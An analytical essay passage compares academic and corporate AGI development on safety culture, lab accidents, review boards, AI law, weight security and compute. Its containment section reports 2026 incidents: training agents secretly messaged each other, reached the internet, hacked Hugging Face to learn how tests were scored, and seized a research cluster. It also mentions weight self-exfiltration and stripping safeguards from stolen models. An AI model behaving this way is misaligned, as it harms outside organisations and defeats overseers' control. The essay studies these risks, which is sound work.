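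Projects' stated goals are more informative. Twelve of the 15 academic projects said they wanted to advance knowledge, while 26 of the 45 corporate projects said they wanted to benefit humanity. Eleven of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals engaged with safety, compared with only 4 of the 11 with purely intellectual goals. These numbers are also small, but they suggest that academic projects may neglect safety because people who treat AGI as a scientific puzzle don't think much about what happens after they solve it, even when they have nothing to sell.

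The survey also excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. It did so because there were too many to survey and some experts doubted that the method would lead to AGI. It excluded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley because the centre works on safety and doesn't build AGI. If a university department had one AGI project that ignored safety and ten people working on safety, the survey would therefore have recorded only the AGI project.

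In the survey, 11 of the 15 academic projects had published at least some of their code, compared with 16 of the 45 corporate ones, so outside critics had more to examine. But six of the nine projects with known military connections were academic. The survey defined a connection broadly, and most of these projects only had research grants from bodies such as DARPA. Even so, at least 40% of the academic projects would not meet the definition of an independent academic lab. The researchers could rule out military ties for only two projects, both academic.

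There seems to be no later survey of AGI projects. The nearest substitute counts papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used an AI model to sort generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They found 795 papers on safety and reliability from the universities and 383 from the companies. As a share of all their papers, that is about 12% for the universities and 15% for the companies, if the totals in the table leave out the safety papers. (They add up to the paper's overall figure of 9,439 only on that reading.)

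The companies are again ahead by a few points, but this measure is also rough because "safety and reliability" covers everything from alignment to biased answers. Strauss and colleagues say that by the end of the period only academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias. They also suspect that companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities. But a company that publishes excellent safety research can still release a model too early, so papers are better evidence of interest in safety than of caution.

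The opinions of academics and AGI lab staff differ even less. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked experts how strongly they agreed, on a scale with a maximum of 2, that AGI labs should adopt various safety practices. Support for testing models for dangerous capabilities averaged 1.92 among 25 people from AGI labs and 1.91 among 11 academics. Academics in general may also have become more cautious since 2020. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* summarises a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, two thirds of them academics, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. However, what researchers say about safety can differ greatly from what they do, as it has in chemistry.

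### Accidents in chemistry laboratories

In 2013, three chemical industry executives wrote that researchers were 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic lab than in an industrial one. The figure is wrong, but people still repeat it. *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* (Chemjobber, 2016) reprints the correction that *Chemical and Engineering News* eventually attached to the letter. The executives had compared the injury rate for whole universities, including groundskeepers and dining staff, with the rate for all of Dow Chemical. University data may also omit injuries to students, so the 11-fold figure could be too high or too low. According to an exchange archived by ILPI, a laboratory safety site, Dow said its research labs had about the same injury rate as the rest of the company, but nobody had a matching figure for university labs.

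Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, found no university, regulator or professional body that collates how often accidents happen in academic labs. The US Chemical Safety Board had counted 120 accidents since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths, but universities have to report only the worst ones. In the studies that asked, between 25% and 38% of laboratory workers had been involved in an accident or injury that their supervisor never heard about.

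The most useful comparison concerns habits. Ménard and Trant cite a survey by Schröder and colleagues that asked researchers in three kinds of laboratory about their own practice:

| Researchers who said they | University | Government | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessed the risks before laboratory work | 18% | 36% | 43% |
| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

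Universities do worst on all three measures. The answers are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how well they follow rules. Industrial chemists who could lose their jobs for not wearing goggles may overstate it more, so the true gap could be smaller. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the gap, since safety training and perceptions of risk were similar in all three groups, according to Kansas State University's summary of what appears to be the same survey.

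Poor safety habits don't necessarily lead to more serious accidents. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* argues that academic labs have fewer serious accidents than industry because they work on a small scale, intermittently and with fewer people. But it adds that a university that has never had a serious accident has little reason to improve. An academic AGI project would lose the protection of small scale as it grew, and it could easily keep the poor safety habits.

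Two well-known accidents show how universities let these habits continue. In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), spilled a chemical that ignites in air. Her clothes caught fire, and she died three weeks later. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, and her professor said he had not trained her to handle such chemicals. In the previous 14 months UCLA had failed to report two similar accidents to the state regulator. UCLA's safety officers knew that people in its labs often went without protective equipment, but they had no power to punish anyone.

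Just over a year later, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when a compound exploded. In its case study, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) blamed systemic deficiencies in the university as well as events in the lab. CSB's *Texas Tech University Chemistry Lab Explosion* traces the work to a contract from the US Department of Homeland Security, so the lab was not strictly independent. After its investigation, CSB (2011) asked the American Chemical Society to write guidelines for judging hazards in research labs.

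These cases count against the idea that one worried person in a small team can stop dangerous work. UCLA had safety staff, but professors could ignore them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say in *Safe Science* (2014) that it is often much harder to work out who is responsible for safety at a university than in industry. Ménard and Trant knew of no professor who had lost a job or a grant over a poor safety record.

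Junior researchers may also see dangers that their supervisors don't. *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, in Scientific American, reports on a survey that *Nature* ran with UCLA, in which about 40% of junior scientists said that people worked alone in their lab every day, compared with only 26% of senior scientists. In a small team, the professor ought to know how often people work alone.

There is little sign that the problem has gone away. *From Survey to Action* (2026) surveyed 245 laboratory workers at a large American research university. About half (52%) described their lab as moderate or high risk, yet 96% called it safe. Only 68% said their lab recorded near misses. The survey did not cover industrial labs, and workers at a chemical company might well give similar answers. University researchers will evidently accept outside checks. Of those who knew about the university's safety inspections,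 89% found them helpful, and the complaints were often that inspectors were too adversarial or too inconsistent.

How much of this applies to AI is debatable. The accident figures are irrelevant because training a model doesn't physically injure researchers. Chemists who skip goggles also mostly endanger themselves, and people will take risks with themselves that they wouldn't take with strangers. But the university would be organised the same way. An AGI team there would probably have a professor who runs the group with little supervision, students who need the professor's support and leave after a few years, and safety staff from a central office who understand the work less well than the people doing it. The team might also never find out that its model was misaligned if there were no obvious signs, whereas a chemist finds out quickly when a precaution was necessary. It would therefore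 rely even more on the habits that university labs seem to lack.

### Pathogens and the scientists who stopped

Research on germs can also endanger people who take no part in it. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, and how it reached her is still disputed. The World Health Organization had already refused to make the laboratory one of its official smallpox centres, partly because of safety concerns.

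Texas A&M University had a less deadly accident but handled it worse. In 2006 a researcher there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to the germ. The university didn't report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, as the law required. The infection became public the following year only because a small watchdog group requested records. The CDC then suspended the university's research on the most dangerous agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Texas A&M apparently kept quiet to protect its federal research money and reputation, even though it had no commercial product at stake.

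Companies and governments have leaked germs as well. In 2014 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline accidentally released 45 litres of live polio virus solution from a vaccine plant in Belgium, and CDC staff exposed dozens of colleagues to anthrax. In 2019 a state-owned vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant and infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis. That outbreak was far larger than either university accident, partly because a factory handles more germs than a laboratory. Nobody publishes comparable accident rates for universities, companies and governments, so these cases show that universities have serious accidents and conceal some of them, but not that they do so more often than companies or governments.

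The best evidence for academic restraint also comes from biology. If the academic case is right, university teams will drop promising work, without orders, because of a danger they have found themselves. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a scientist at another laboratory, phoned him to object. Berg asked other colleagues, decided he couldn't rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop certain kinds of genetic engineering, and as far as anyone knows they did. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules.

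This is close to what supporters of an academic AGI lab hope for, including the single objection that changed a plan. It also happened when almost everyone in the field worked at a university or a public institute; Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976. But the pause was short and covered only some experiments, and the scientists expected to resume once they had rules. They also did not believe, as a professor with an AGI might, that a less careful rival would take over the world if they waited.

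A later case in biology is less encouraging. In 2011 two university teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 the leaders of both teams joined other flu researchers in announcing a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting about a year. Unlike Berg, who stopped before he did his experiment, they paused after they had their results, in the middle of a public outcry. Both teams published in 2012.

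### An AI experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich experiment is the most relevant recent case because it used AI on people who had never agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments arguing with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers' accounts posed as ordinary users, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first used the old posts of the user being answered to guess that user's age, sex and politics. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting their data, and the moderators told the users in April 2025.

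The university's ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. But its advice was not binding, and the researchers didn't take it. The moderators complained that the researchers had also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

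At first the university defended publication, saying that the study had produced important insights and its risks were minimal. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish.

Nobody involved stood to make money. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI could be, which is a safety question, and they considered the answer important enough to justify deceiving people. A university team with an AGI could reason the same way about testing it on the outside world. Open criticism worked quickly, but only after the experiment was over, which would be too late if an AGI had escaped during such a test.

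A company can run such an experiment without first explaining it to a committee, as the Zurich researchers had to. In January 2012 Facebook changed what almost 700,000 users saw in their news feeds, without telling them, to find out whether sad or happy posts affected their mood. Two of the paper's authors had been at Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board decided that it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

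### What a review board would look at

Most research universities have a committee like Zurich's. In the United States, federal rules require an institutional review board to approve government-funded research on human subjects before it starts. Unlike Zurich's committee, the board can refuse approval. It checks whether participants will give informed consent and whether the benefits justify the risks to them.

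A board that reviews research on human subjects would miss almost everything that makes AGI dangerous. A human subject is a living person whom the researcher interacts with or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Training a model on published text usually involves neither. The rules also tell boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge that the research produces. An AGI project could therefore switch on a system that endangered everyone without the board's review, although it would need approval to pay volunteers to chat with its model.

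Biology offers a closer model, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had rules for research on genetically altered organisms since 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must have a biosafety committee, with at least two outside members, to review all research of that kind on its premises. The committee considers dangers to people outside the laboratory. Companies that take no such money don't have to follow the rules, although some do. American biology therefore supervises universities more strictly than much of industry, but there is no comparable rule for AI.

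Stanford has tried to fill part of the gap with its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply to the university's main AI grant programme have to describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of professors from several fields discusses the statement with them, and Stanford releases the money only after this review is complete. The professors who designed the review reported in 2021 on its first 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the lack of diverse voices in the research plan, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again.

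Those are good results, though they come from the people who run the review and a few willing colleagues. The review is enforced through the grant, so it wouldn't stop a team funded from elsewhere. It also takes place before the research starts. A training run can produce abilities nobody predicted, so an AGI project would need further reviews during the work.

In 2013 Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards for AGI research. As GCRI describes the idea, research institutions would set up boards like those for human subjects research, with the power to restrict AGI research that was too dangerous. Both GCRI surveys endorse the idea, because they found that academics were neglecting safety and because universities already know how to run such boards. The 2020 survey endorsed it a little less strongly, since the number of academic AGI projects had fallen from 21 to 15 in three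 years and a remedy that works mainly at universities would reach fewer projects.

Such a board would give a university an outside check that most companies lack, with the authority to reject a project. However, its members would probably be colleagues of the people they were judging, and their university would become the most famous in the world if the project succeeded. Few of them would understand the system as well as its builders. The board would be more convincing if most of its members came from outside the university and if it could stop a training run as well as refuse to approve one.

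### Which AI laws would apply

The new AI laws aim mainly at companies, though they don't all exempt universities. They differ in how they define the developers they cover:

| Law | Compute that makes a model count | Revenue threshold | Treatment of research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, for models presumed to pose systemic risk | None | Excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research before release |
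| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, for the strictest duties | No general exemption for universities |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, after amendments | The bill passed in June 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research |

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A public body counts as a provider even if it gives the model away, so a European university that released an AGI would have the same duties as a company. But if the university kept the system in the laboratory and used it only for science, the Act wouldn't apply, even though the system could do enormous damage from there. The Act also excludes companies' research before release, but companies normally intend to sell the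 model, so they have to prepare for the duties from the start.

In California, any developer that trains a model above the compute threshold has to report critical safety incidents to the state and publish some information about the model when it releases it. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large university that trained such a model itself would probably be one of them, because it can take in several billion dollars a year from fees, grants, hospitals and investments. A separate non-profit institute with the same researchers and $100 million a year would not have to publish a framework.

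New York's legislature originally used a $100 million threshold for spending on compute to decide which developers the RAISE Act covered. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this with a revenue test close to California's. Compute spending would have been a better measure of danger, because training spending is more informative about the system than revenue is. The original Act also exempted universities to the extent that they were "engaging in academic research". This exemption was broad, because a university building AGI would almost certainly describe its project that way.

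Legislators made these choices because they didn't want to burden small research groups with paperwork, and because no university was close to training a model large enough to be a concern. The second reason would no longer hold if an academic lab were building AGI. Until the laws changed, the lab might have to follow fewer safety rules than a company with an equally dangerous system, and it would depend heavily on its university for supervision.

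## Who could better keep the system secure

The builder of an AGI has to prevent thieves from copying the system and prevent the system from accessing computers without permission. Universities seem less able than the leading companies to prevent theft, though an academic lab would have some advantages. The companies did a poor job of containing their own systems in 2026.

### What a thief gets

Much of the protection around a frontier model is outside the model. The company runs it on its own servers, where filters block some requests, monitors look for misuse, and staff can ban a user or switch the model off. A thief who copies the weights and runs them elsewhere avoids all of these safeguards. The stolen model will still refuse some requests because its builder trained it to, but Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on the strictest level of AI security, points out in the talk *Security*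 that a thief can remove that training too. The builder can't correct the stolen copy or get it back.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running it cost less than a cent per thousand words. If a lab spent three extra years making its AGI safe, a thief could undo that work within hours.

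Research ideas are worth stealing as well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who stole a year's worth of ideas could therefore match a model with roughly a third of the compute they would otherwise need. Weights fill a lot of storage and can stay on a few guarded servers, but an idea can leak in a conversation or a conference talk.

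### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels by the attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, restricted access to sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
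| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

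RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that strength against one doesn't make up for weakness against another. The experts largely agreed on what the lower security levels require but disagreed deeply about the highest. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security services.

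The newest assessment, a 2026 commentary called *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, with a few level 4 measures at Anthropic. A year or so earlier, Thiergart guessed that most of them were just finishing level 2. Each assessment is one person's judgement, since the companies publish few details. If both are about right, the companies have improved but still can't count on stopping a foreign intelligence agency. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development.

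The companies have also made some basic mistakes. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026 a group of outsiders used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company began its limited release. A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of one of its products and information about Mythos. No company is known to have lost its model weights in these incidents, but by 2024 RAND could count one clear case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had permanently leaked. The clear case was LLaMA, which Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. Nobody has publicly established who did it, but the case shows that a builder has little control over its weights once it shares them with outside researchers.

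### How universities compare

Universities run their networks to let thousands of people connect their own devices and work with colleagues elsewhere. Doctoral students leave after a few years, postdoctoral researchers often sooner, and visitors after a term. Each needs an account that someone must close when they leave. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a major risk. A level 3 organisation needs a programme to monitor for insider threats, which few academics would welcome.

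In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, 91% of higher education institutions had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 74% of large businesses. The survey reached only a few dozen universities, and it counts phishing emails that nobody fell for, so it shows mainly that universities are often targeted.

In 2018 US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with hacking 144 American universities and 176 in other countries, breaking into about 8,000 professors' email accounts and stealing over 31 terabytes of data. They also accused the group of hacking 47 companies. The Australian National University discovered in 2019 that intruders had entered its network about six months earlier and reached staff and student records. In May 2020 attackers broke into academic supercomputers across Europe, and Britain's national research supercomputer, ARCHER, closed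 for over a week. An academic AGI lab without access to a company's computers would probably train its model on machines like these, which many institutions share.

Under a 2021 presidential memorandum, American agencies must require a research-security programme at any institution that gets more than $50 million a year in federal research money. The programme has to cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. This should help with careless habits and hidden foreign ties, but it falls far short of protecting against a determined state.

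Labs also have to follow the security rules. The US government accused Georgia Tech of letting a cybersecurity lab with military contracts go without antivirus software until December 2021 because the professor in charge objected to it. The contracts required a security standard that RAND includes in level 3. Georgia Tech disputed the claims and settled in 2025 for $875,000 without admitting liability. If the accusation was true, the professor overrode the university's security policy, much as UCLA's chemists ignored their safety officers.

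Still, a small academic lab could take some security measures that a company would find difficult. Some of RAND's experts thought weights couldn't be secure if more than a few dozen people had access to them. A team of fifteen would meet that condition. Companies also have to keep their models online for customers, which makes isolation hard, whereas a lab with no customers could disconnect its AGI from the internet. Strict security also slows research. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt level 5 alone, partly because less careful companies would rush ahead. A lab willing to let others build AGI first could accept the delay.

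How much worse can the lab's security be before its other advantages stop mattering? Take the invented figures from the start of the comparison, a 20% risk of catastrophe from a company's AGI and 10% from an academic lab's, and suppose that a stolen copy would cause a catastrophe half the time. If thieves have a 10% chance of robbing the company, its total risk is

1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24%

The lab's total equals the company's when the lab's chance of being robbed is about 31%, so the lab can be three times as likely to be robbed and still be as safe. If that chance is 60%, the lab's total is 37%, much worse than the company's. But if a top intelligence agency would certainly rob either one, the totals are 60% for the company and 55% for the lab, so the choice of builder makes very little difference.

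### A closed national facility

Supporters of an academic lab can reply that nobody would build AGI on an ordinary campus. Universities already run closed laboratories. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, on its own from 1943 to 2006. An AGI team could work in a similar place, with guards, vetted staff and its own computers.

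Strict security would probably solve most of an academic lab's problems with open networks and visitors. Insiders could still steal secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did when he passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from inside Los Alamos. Strict security would also remove much of what makes a lab academic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the two highest levels of protection for research ideas could mean isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Staff would know only the parts of the project they needed. A doctoral student couldn't publish a thesis, and colleagues at other universities couldn't check it for mistakes.

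The lab would keep its freedom from shareholders and launch dates. It might keep some peer criticism too, if outside scientists with clearance could inspect the whole project. But the people who know how to stop foreign spies mostly work for intelligence and defence agencies, so the lab would have trouble keeping its distance from the military. The government could also take control of the system more easily, since it would already be guarding it. Companies face a similar choice at these levels. Thiergart thinks American security clearances are too slow for them, and that dividing up information the way governments usually do would reduce productivity too much.

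### Keeping the system in

An AGI might escape without anyone stealing it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could copy its own weights off the developer's machines before its training was finished. Nobody has reported that in the 2026 incidents, but company systems repeatedly accessed outside computers without permission.

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when agents in training found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either for many of them. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal service, and security staff repaired it without realizing what the agents had used it for. OpenAI then resumed testing the models' hacking skills, and by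 8 July the agents were communicating again.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack without being told to. Many had test problems with no solution and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents read the messages, decided that the hacking was unethical and refused to take part.

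OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for some login credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. By then the agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, copied some private test material into a public dataset and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. It locked away the weights of the main model involved, moved staff to security work and paused some training, which it says caused significant costs and delays.

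Better equipment would not have helped much, because OpenAI already had software for monitoring models' reasoning that would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI wasn't running it on these tests. When it later gave a model the setup and instructions that ChatGPT customers get, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

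Other companies besides OpenAI have had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the break-ins date back to April and happened during tests that were set up incorrectly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

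These cases are evidence against the claim that a lab can contain its systems by spending more money. They also give some support to small teams, because the people handling the July outage didn't know what another team had seen in May, and in a group of fifteen somebody would probably have mentioned it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

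But a group of fifteen would have struggled to investigate the attack afterwards. OpenAI had security staff to trace the agents through its systems, and it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. The three outside researchers spent six days on site and used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, largely to read transcripts too long for people to get through. Even so, they warn that the AI agents they had to rely on were often unreliable. A university lab without such resources might stop the same attack sooner if it noticed, but it would be less likely to find out afterwards what its system had done, and might learn of the attack only from the victim. No academic lab is known to have run agents this capable on this scale, so we can only guess how well one would do.

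### Publishing and secrecy

Keeping a system secure conflicts with the academic habit of publishing. For example, when two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, they published its weights, its training code, the means to reconstruct its training data, and versions saved during training. Anyone can check what the model learned from, repeat parts of the work or look for faults without asking permission.

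Companies are much less open. OpenAI gave METR's team over a thousand complete transcripts but, to protect intellectual property, let it publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

Apertus is well behind the frontier, though, so its release gave criminals and foreign states little they didn't already have. A lab that released an AGI could not take it back. RAND notes that once a model is public, securing particular copies has no value. Publication would also defeat containment, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without monitoring. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

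Advocates of open weights mostly accept that some models would be too dangerous to release. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) says that the company won't release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. OpenAI used a similar test for the open models it released in August 2025. It trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could, and released the models after finding that these versions stayed below its "High" level of risk.

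More cautious writers set roughly the same limit but want the evidence earlier. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that some models may soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should assess the risks before releasing the weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration started from the opposite presumption in 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep monitoring for such evidence. Jeremy Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), worries more about restriction, because it could leave a few organisations in control of a very powerful technology.

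By either of the first two standards, a lab shouldn't publish the weights of an AGI. Such a system would presumably match people at biology and hacking, and once someone removed its safeguards, it would help anyone who asked. Only someone who feared concentrated power more than misuse would have a good reason to publish the weights.

Outside researchers could still examine the model on the lab's premises, as METR's team did at OpenAI. But the lab would have to start keeping secrets before it had AGI, because a training run can produce abilities that nobody expected. Bergal (2020) observes in *AGI in a vulnerable world* that secrecy makes it harder to recruit researchers. A company can make up for that with high salaries, while a university mostly offers the chance to publish.

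## Whether an academic lab could afford to build AGI

A university can't match a company's salaries, and the gap in computing power is much larger. Over 90% of the notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025 came from companies, and most of the rest came from joint teams of companies and universities. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the list, chooses models partly because they advance the state of the art, which favours developers with more computing power.

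The difference in money is even larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Most of it is for AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey of 57 American computing departments in which a department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million a year on research. At their planned rate, the four companies would spend that much in a little over half an hour.

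Individual academics have very little computing equipment. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that the typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud company. The survey was small and most respondents were PhD students, so it is weak evidence of what a university could assemble for one big project, but it does show what such a project would start with. The paper estimated that training a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, would take 170 days on four high-end chips of the time.

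### What public money has built

Apertus is the best example of what universities can do with a national supercomputer. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained it on Alps, which has 10,752 GPUs. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that the larger version of the model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in over 1,800 languages. The main run used up to 4,096 GPUs at once, about 6 million GPU-hours and 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

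Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus had four million downloads in its first year and has at least 70 deployments, including one that translates official documents for the canton of Ticino. But the 70-billion-parameter model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi, whose company builds products with Apertus, estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

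Some of that gap comes from the team's decision to respect the wishes of website owners who had opted out of AI training by leaving out their pages. A researcher at AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus, says that restricting data this way lowers performance. A careful academic lab would probably make more choices like this, and each would put it a little further behind.

Apertus is also a poor test of what universities could do if they tried to reach AGI, because its builders weren't trying to. When an updated version came out in July, CSCS (2026) quoted one of the project's leaders as saying it was not about competing with companies' frontier models.

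The technical report lists 17 people in the core team and about 70 other contributors, so the team was larger than a small academic group in which everyone would hear about a strange result. Besiroglu and colleagues note that individuals or small teams do much of the PhD research in machine learning, so a university would have to organise an AGI project differently from most of its research.

The other public efforts are smaller or spread more thinly. The £60 million for the two British labs covers six years, which is about £5 million a year each if they share it equally. Computer Weekly says the labs will also get access to computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. University College London leads one lab, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners, and Oxford hosts the other. Both are looking for new methods, and neither has enough money to train a frontier model with existing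 ones.

The US National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing power, data and models. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run it. This is useful for hundreds of modest projects, but an AGI project would need most of the machines. The Swiss have already had some debate about how much of their public computing power Apertus uses.

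Klosowski (2026) suggests in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that universities lend each other spare time on their computers. That could help with testing finished models. But a large training run requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, and 41% of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey said their cluster couldn't even split one job across several machines.

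### Training Grok 4 on a national supercomputer

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 74 times as much as Apertus. Suppose that an academic lab had 10,000 chips, almost as many as Alps, and that each delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. A run as large as Grok 4's would take

5 × 10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

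or about four years. The assumed speed is generous. Apertus's figures imply about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip, which would lengthen the run to five years, without counting breakdowns.

To finish in 90 days, the lab would need about 160,000 chips. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a fast chip at about $30,000 in 2024, so the chips alone would cost about $4.8 billion, less than 1% of what the four companies plan to spend this year.

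Better methods would shorten the run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed halves every eight months, which is an improvement by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The next table shows what happens if methods improve by a factor of 3 or, more optimistically, 6 a year, and the lab uses the best methods available on the day it starts.

| Wait before starting | Length of run, 3× a year | Total time, 3× a year | Length of run, 6× a year | Total time, 6× a year |
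| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 year | 16 months | 2.3 years | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 5 months | 2.4 years | 6 weeks | 2.1 years |

The lab would finish soonest if it waited a little over a year before starting. But the finished system would be about as good as Grok 4, which is already more than a year old. Allen and Taufer say the compute used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that continued for another 2.3 years, the largest runs would grow about 46-fold. Companies would also use more efficient training methods, so these methods would shorten the lab's run but not help it catch up with them.

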